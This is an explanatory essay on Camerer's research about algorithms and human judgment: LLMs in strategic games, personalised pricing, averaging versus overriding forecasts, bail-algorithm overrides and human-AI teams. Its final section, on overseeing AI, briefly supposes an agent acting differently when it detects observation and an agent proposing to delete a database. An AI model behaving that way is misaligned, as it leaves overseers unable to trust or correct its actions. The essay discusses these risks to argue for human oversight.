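Predicting the choices of level 0 players who choose whatever stands out requires knowing what people will notice. For pictures, Camerer uses SAM, the gaze-predicting algorithm he praised in Human Centered. He and his colleagues are considering running it on several thousand credit card offers to predict what people would look at and in what order. This could show, for example, how large an interest rate has to be printed before anyone notices it. He says they would probably also track real people's eyes.

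### Language models in place of people

SAM and the cognitive hierarchy predict what people do. A language model can also take a person's place in an experiment, but in strategic games it often doesn't behave as a person would. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 411 people playing 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents with exploitable habits. Four language models played the same opponents. Against opponents with fixed habits, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they spotted the habits sooner. GPT OSS 120B, an open model, got worse as the game went on.

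The researchers then had an AI system write short programs to predict each player's next move. The program that best described people was worse at predicting the language models than programs written for those models, and those programs were worse at predicting people. In the human program, the player tracks only how often the opponent has made each move. In the Gemini programs, the player tracks which move tends to follow which, and the program for GPT 5.1 is more elaborate. All of the programs describe level 1 players, because none allows for an opponent who is also studying the player. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may differ from people even more.

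Other games give similar but less consistent results. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) compiles 15 studies that compare language models with people. In the closest match, Mei and colleagues found GPT-4 indistinguishable on average from a randomly chosen person across several games. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. In games like guessing two-thirds of the average, language models choose numbers closer to zero than people do, which is a poor strategy against people. People also choose lower numbers when they know they are playing language models. The hierarchy model can explain this if people expect AI opponents to reason further than human ones.

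Teo argues that language models were trained on the textbook solutions to famous games and simply retrieve them, so they don't make the errors that people make because of limited computation. The argument fits the guessing game but not the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to betray and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people did. Training that rewards agreeable answers might explain the cooperation better.

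Outside games, the results depend on the kind of bias. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models questions that psychologists had used to reveal biases in people. In one pair of questions, about gains and losses, someone who has received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Someone who has received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Counting the money already received, both choices are between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second.

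| Questions | Older model | Newer, smaller model | Newer, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences: human-like answers out of 6 | Claude 2: 1 | Claude 3 Haiku: 3 | Claude 3 Opus: 4 |
| Beliefs: correct answers out of 10 | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 2 | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 10 |

As models improved, their preferences became more like people's, but their probability judgments became less so. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings explains the preferences, and that more data and computing power explain the better judgments. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the split is a problem for anyone who wants to use a single model in place of human subjects.

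Language models also show overconfidence, the bias Camerer most wants to explain, but in a different form. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who were completely sure of an answer were right 81 percent of the time, much like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. But people were realistic when they were unsure, and those who gave themselves a 50 percent chance were right 54 percent of the time. Overall, people were far less overconfident than language models of similar accuracy. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* found an exception in Claude Sonnet, which underestimated its performance in advance in both studies that included it.

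### The same behavior from a different mechanism

A machine can also behave exactly as people do, but for different reasons. Camerer told Human Centered that understanding a system requires knowing what problem it solves, what procedure it follows, and how the brain or machine carries out that procedure, a scheme he took from the vision researcher David Marr. Accurate prediction does not answer any of these questions. Camerer's chapter reports that neural networks often predicted choices in games better than the cognitive hierarchy model, even when the networks' design included no steps of reasoning about other players.

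The same problem would remain if someone ran Camerer's test and it succeeded. An algorithm that overfits might make the same mistakes as Oskamp's clinicians even though the clinicians were just reassured by having read more. An experimenter could separate the two explanations, for example, by adding pages of obvious filler, which would give readers more to read but nothing new to build a story from. If confidence still rose, overfitting would not be the reason.

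Researchers have gone further with games, because they can watch people gather information. A player who never looks at the opponent's payoffs cannot be working out the opponent's best move. Camerer and others have used eye tracking to check whether players look up the numbers their supposed level of reasoning requires. In the interview with Ritholtz, he said players can't report this themselves, because they may look at dozens of things very quickly and have no conscious access to the process. He thinks the brain scans of strategic thinking mostly support the hierarchy of reasoning levels but haven't taught researchers much. For language models, Wang and colleagues treat their programs as hypotheses and propose examining the models' internal states to see whether the models carry out the calculations the programs describe.

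## When algorithms help or exploit people, and what human oversight adds

Companies can use AI to make up for people's limits or to profit from them. In the third part of his 2019 chapter, Camerer describes AI as "a bionic patch, or malware, for human limits." Both uses depend on predicting what a person wants, whether to show them a film they will enjoy or to charge them the most they would pay to see it.

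### Recommendations and personalized prices

Camerer's example of the patch is the recommender system, which predicts how much someone will like a film or book they have never tried, using their past choices and ratings and those of many other people. This helps because nobody can remember or compare thousands of films. Netflix's data scientists reported that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, after looking at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail. Netflix also wants members to understand why a title might interest them, and it heads one row of suggestions "Because You Watched." Camerer links members' trust in Netflix to this understanding and to what they learn from good and bad suggestions, but he has no data on either.

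Camerer's example of the malware is personalized pricing. Suppose three people would pay up to $30, $20 and $12 for the same app. A seller who has to charge everyone the same price earns the most by charging $20, which two people pay, for a total of $40. A seller who knows what each person would pay can charge $30, $20 and $12 and earn $62. The first buyer then pays $10 more than under the single price, while the third can now buy the app. But if the first buyer passes for someone who would pay only $12, they save $8 compared with the single price. Camerer expects that, in general, habitual buyers and careless shoppers will lose, and savvy ones who fool the algorithm will gain. He suspects that consumers as a whole will be worse off in many industries, but calls this a conjecture.

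He also expects people to accept large price differences if the products differ slightly or the company can explain why the differences are fair. The app's seller could say that the buyer who pays $30 helps subsidize the one who pays $12. Camerer bases this on a 1986 study by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, according to which people don't mind a surcharge if higher costs at least partly justify it. He recalls Kahneman and Thaler joking that a restaurant could charge more on Saturday nights if it added a mariachi band, even if most customers disliked mariachi.

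In an experiment on personalized prices, Heiny and colleagues (2025), whose work Irlenbusch reviews, found that consumers hide information when a single company would use it to charge loyal customers more, and share it when sharing makes companies compete on price. As Camerer predicted, people try to outwit the algorithm, but this may not help them much. In another experiment, Hillenbrand and Hippel (2025) found that even fully informed shoppers who respond as well as they can are worse off when sellers base prices on their searches. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal Management Science, summarizes their article.

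Neither experiment tests whether a good explanation makes people see personalized prices as fair, which is part of Camerer's conjecture. There is some reason to doubt it, because Dargnies and colleagues found in a hiring study that explaining how an algorithm worked made little difference to whether workers chose it. Whether it ignored gender mattered more, since 59 percent chose it when it did and 47 percent when it did not. Shoppers may likewise reject a price based on something they consider illegitimate, however well the company explains it.

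### Algorithms that help people choose for themselves

A recommender system that learns from past choices also learns from past mistakes. Someone who often starts another episode at 2 a.m. and regrets it will get more suggestions at 2 a.m. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, want algorithms that instead help people make the choice they would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. They call this choice "reflective equilibrium," a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls. They define a mistake as

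mistake = actual choice − considered choice,

and compare policies by what each assumes about it. Leaving people alone assumes that they make no mistakes. A nudge, such as enrolling workers in a savings plan unless they opt out, assumes that most people err in the same direction. A recommender system assumes that the mistakes of similar people cancel out.

Suppose two similar workers each save 5 percent of their pay. After careful thought, one would save 10 percent, and the other, who has credit card debt, would save 2 percent. A default of 10 percent corrects the first worker's mistake but makes the second worker's worse, because that worker now saves 8 points too much instead of 3. A recommender system finds that people like them save 5 percent and suggests 5 percent to both. An adviser who asked about debt could help each of them.

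Ludwig and colleagues base their proposal on Save More Tomorrow, a program in which a human consultant discussed savings with employees. Of 315 employees offered advice, 286 accepted. Of those who met the consultant, 28 percent raised their savings immediately, 56 percent committed to doing so at their next pay raise, and 16 percent made no change. The researchers think an algorithm could give such advice cheaply to everyone, and could also protect customers from companies that keep rewording their terms. They had a language model rewrite two confusing credit card offers, which made the late fees much easier to find, but they did not test whether people who read the rewritten offers chose better cards.

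It is hard to know when someone has reached reflective equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues suggest showing a random sample of users different suggestions and framings of the decision. If a user's choice stays the same, it is probably the considered one. They call this test imperfect. One problem is that habit can also make a choice stable. A customer who renews an overpriced subscription every year, whatever anyone tells them, would pass. It also matters who runs the algorithm, since a company that profits from such renewals has little reason to question them.

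### What a model of a judge leaves out

Ludwig and colleagues want to keep people involved partly because people often have information that an algorithm lacks. Camerer's dissertation suggested this too, because most of the residual (the part of a judge's ratings that a model of the judge leaves out) was not noise.

For Blattberg and Hoch's managers, the residual had a correlation of about .30 with outcomes, so it explained about 9 percent of the variation in outcomes. Blattberg and Hoch report in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* that combining the model's and manager's forecasts beat using either alone in all five business forecasting situations they studied. On average, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation than the better of the two. Weighting the two forecasts equally requires no data on how good the manager is.

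Averaging works because some of the errors cancel out. If neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low, the average is more accurate than the model alone whenever

r² + 2ρr < 3,

where r is the manager's typical error divided by the model's, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is .5, r can be as high as 1.3, so a manager whose errors are up to 30 percent larger than the model's still improves the forecast. If the errors are unrelated, the manager's can be up to 73 percent larger. But if the two always err together, a manager who is less accurate than the model only makes the forecast worse.

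Medical diagnosis is a newer example. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups combining people and AI were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors.

### Why averaging differs from overriding

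A manager who overrides a model replaces its forecast completely. Suppose the model predicts that customers will redeem 100 coupons, the manager predicts 140, and one of them is exactly right. The average, 120, is off by 20 either way, while an override is off by 40 if the model was right. If forecasts are judged by squared error, averaging always scores 400, and overriding scores 1,600 when the manager is wrong and 0 when the manager is right. Overriding is therefore better than averaging only if the manager is right in more than three-quarters of such disagreements, and following the model is better than averaging only if the manager is right in fewer than a quarter.

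A manager who can freely override the forecast also has to judge when to step in, and may do so because of a bad mood or a recent surprise. Averaging avoids this by using the same weights every time, but the manager can then move the forecast only halfway, even if they know that the coupons are misprinted and no shop will accept them.

People who can choose how much to follow an algorithm often choose badly. In three experiments on forecasting demand, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people gave the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked. They followed it too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, according to the special issue's introduction. In the Cologne experiment, by contrast, explaining a simple rule made people use it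 less. A list of inputs may help more because it shows people what information the algorithm doesn't use.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

The strongest evidence against letting people freely override algorithms comes from bail decisions, in which American judges decide whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. By law, judges must base this decision on what they predict the defendant would do if released. Camerer cites *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) as a modern version of the old comparisons between clinicians and formulas. In the paper's simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8 percent while jailing the same share of defendants, or reduce the jail population by 42.0 percent with no increase in crime.

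Such comparisons are difficult because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Judges may also care about outcomes other than overall crime, such as violence or racial inequality, but in the simulation both violent crime and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail also fell. The simulation replaces judges with the algorithm, so it doesn't show how well judges would decide with its advice.

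Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges who had such advice in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases. They did so in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't count as less accurate just for being more lenient. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other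 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent made overrides no better than random.

Angelova and colleagues then repeated, in effect, the comparison from Camerer's dissertation. They built a model that predicted judges' release decisions from the information available to the algorithm. The good judges were more accurate than the model of their decisions, and the other judges were less accurate. So the residual, the part of a judge's decisions that the model doesn't predict, can contain insight or error, depending on the judge.

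More accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and had similar years of experience. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after a different defendant, out on pretrial release, was arrested for a serious violent offense. In a survey, the less accurate judges placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

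These judges usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. People who spend more time with a defendant might learn more useful information. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing reelection followed more of the recommendations to detain just before the vote, when public pressure was higher, but misconduct hardly changed.

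A recommendation can also influence judges without giving them any new information about risk. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive explicit recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the decision turns out badly.

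### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

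One of the studies they cite shows both patterns, using an AI system of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classify birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results offer little evidence about averaging human and AI judgments. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Results varied widely, and human-AI combinations did better when people created something, such as a text or image, than when they chose among fixed options. The experiments predate most research on current language models.

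Later studies show more clearly when people help. In a field experiment on loan applications, human evaluators and an algorithm together did better than either alone in all four conditions. The special issue's introduction attributes this to evaluators who noticed contradictions in the algorithm's recommendations and corrected them. At a car parts chain, letting people adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92 percent on average. They helped most with products that had high margins or little sales history. This fits the older finding that experts are better at supplying inputs than at combining them.

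In other cases, people had useful information but did not act on it. Garcia and colleagues (2025) found that hotel managers knew things that a pricing algorithm did not, but changed prices so rarely that letting the algorithm set them would have earned more. Irlenbusch describes a study of teacher hiring in Ghana (Awuah and colleagues, 2026) in which full automation did better than evaluators who ignored the AI's recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading.

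Relying too much on AI causes a different problem. Fügener and colleagues (2021) found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their judgments more alike, which weakens the advantage of asking several people. In the averaging formula, advice from the same system raises ρ. Knowing that advice comes from an AI doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Leib and colleagues (2024) found that people followed AI advice that encouraged dishonesty about as often whether or not they knew its source.

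A person may also be useful without improving an algorithm's advice. Yang and colleagues (2025) studied customers who received AI-based investment advice with or without a human adviser. The human did not make the advice better, but customers trusted it more and followed it more often, especially for risky investments, and were better off as a result. The same trust would have hurt them if the advice had been bad.

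### Implications for overseeing AI

Camerer's chapter discusses algorithms that predict things like choices and students' success. It offers no theory of how people should oversee advanced AI and doesn't discuss who should be able to stop an algorithm. The implications below are inferences from the research on prediction, and Camerer has not made or endorsed them.

An organization that makes many similar predictions and later learns the outcomes should probably ask people for their forecasts before showing them the algorithm's, and then average the two. Asking first keeps people's errors more independent of the algorithm's. Where overrides are necessary, it would make sense to reserve them for people with a good record, but such people are hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably measure the skill of individual judges even with 37,855 cases. It might be more practical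 to allow an override only when the person can name a relevant fact that the algorithm did not have.

Some of this may not apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can act before anyone reviews them. If an agent proposes deleting a database and its supervisor objects, they can't compromise by averaging their judgments. Outcomes are also harder to observe. Courts record whether a defendant appears, but a flaw in an agent's work may go unnoticed for months. An agent may also behave differently when it detects that someone is watching, unlike a three-variable formula.

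Average accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight when a few errors do far more damage than the rest. Suppose a reviewer blocks 21 of an agent's actions. Twenty were harmless, and blocking them cost $100 each, but the other would have done $50,000 of damage. The reviewer was wrong 20 times out of 21 and still saved a net $48,000. A bail judge with that record would score badly in a study that counts all errors equally.

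The results of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people will add less as AI systems outperform them at more tasks. But in those experiments, people mostly had to decide whether the AI's answer was right, often with no way to check it. Some work is easier to check than to produce, so a person can catch an AI's errors in it without being better at the task. For example, a programmer may be able to test code they could not have written.
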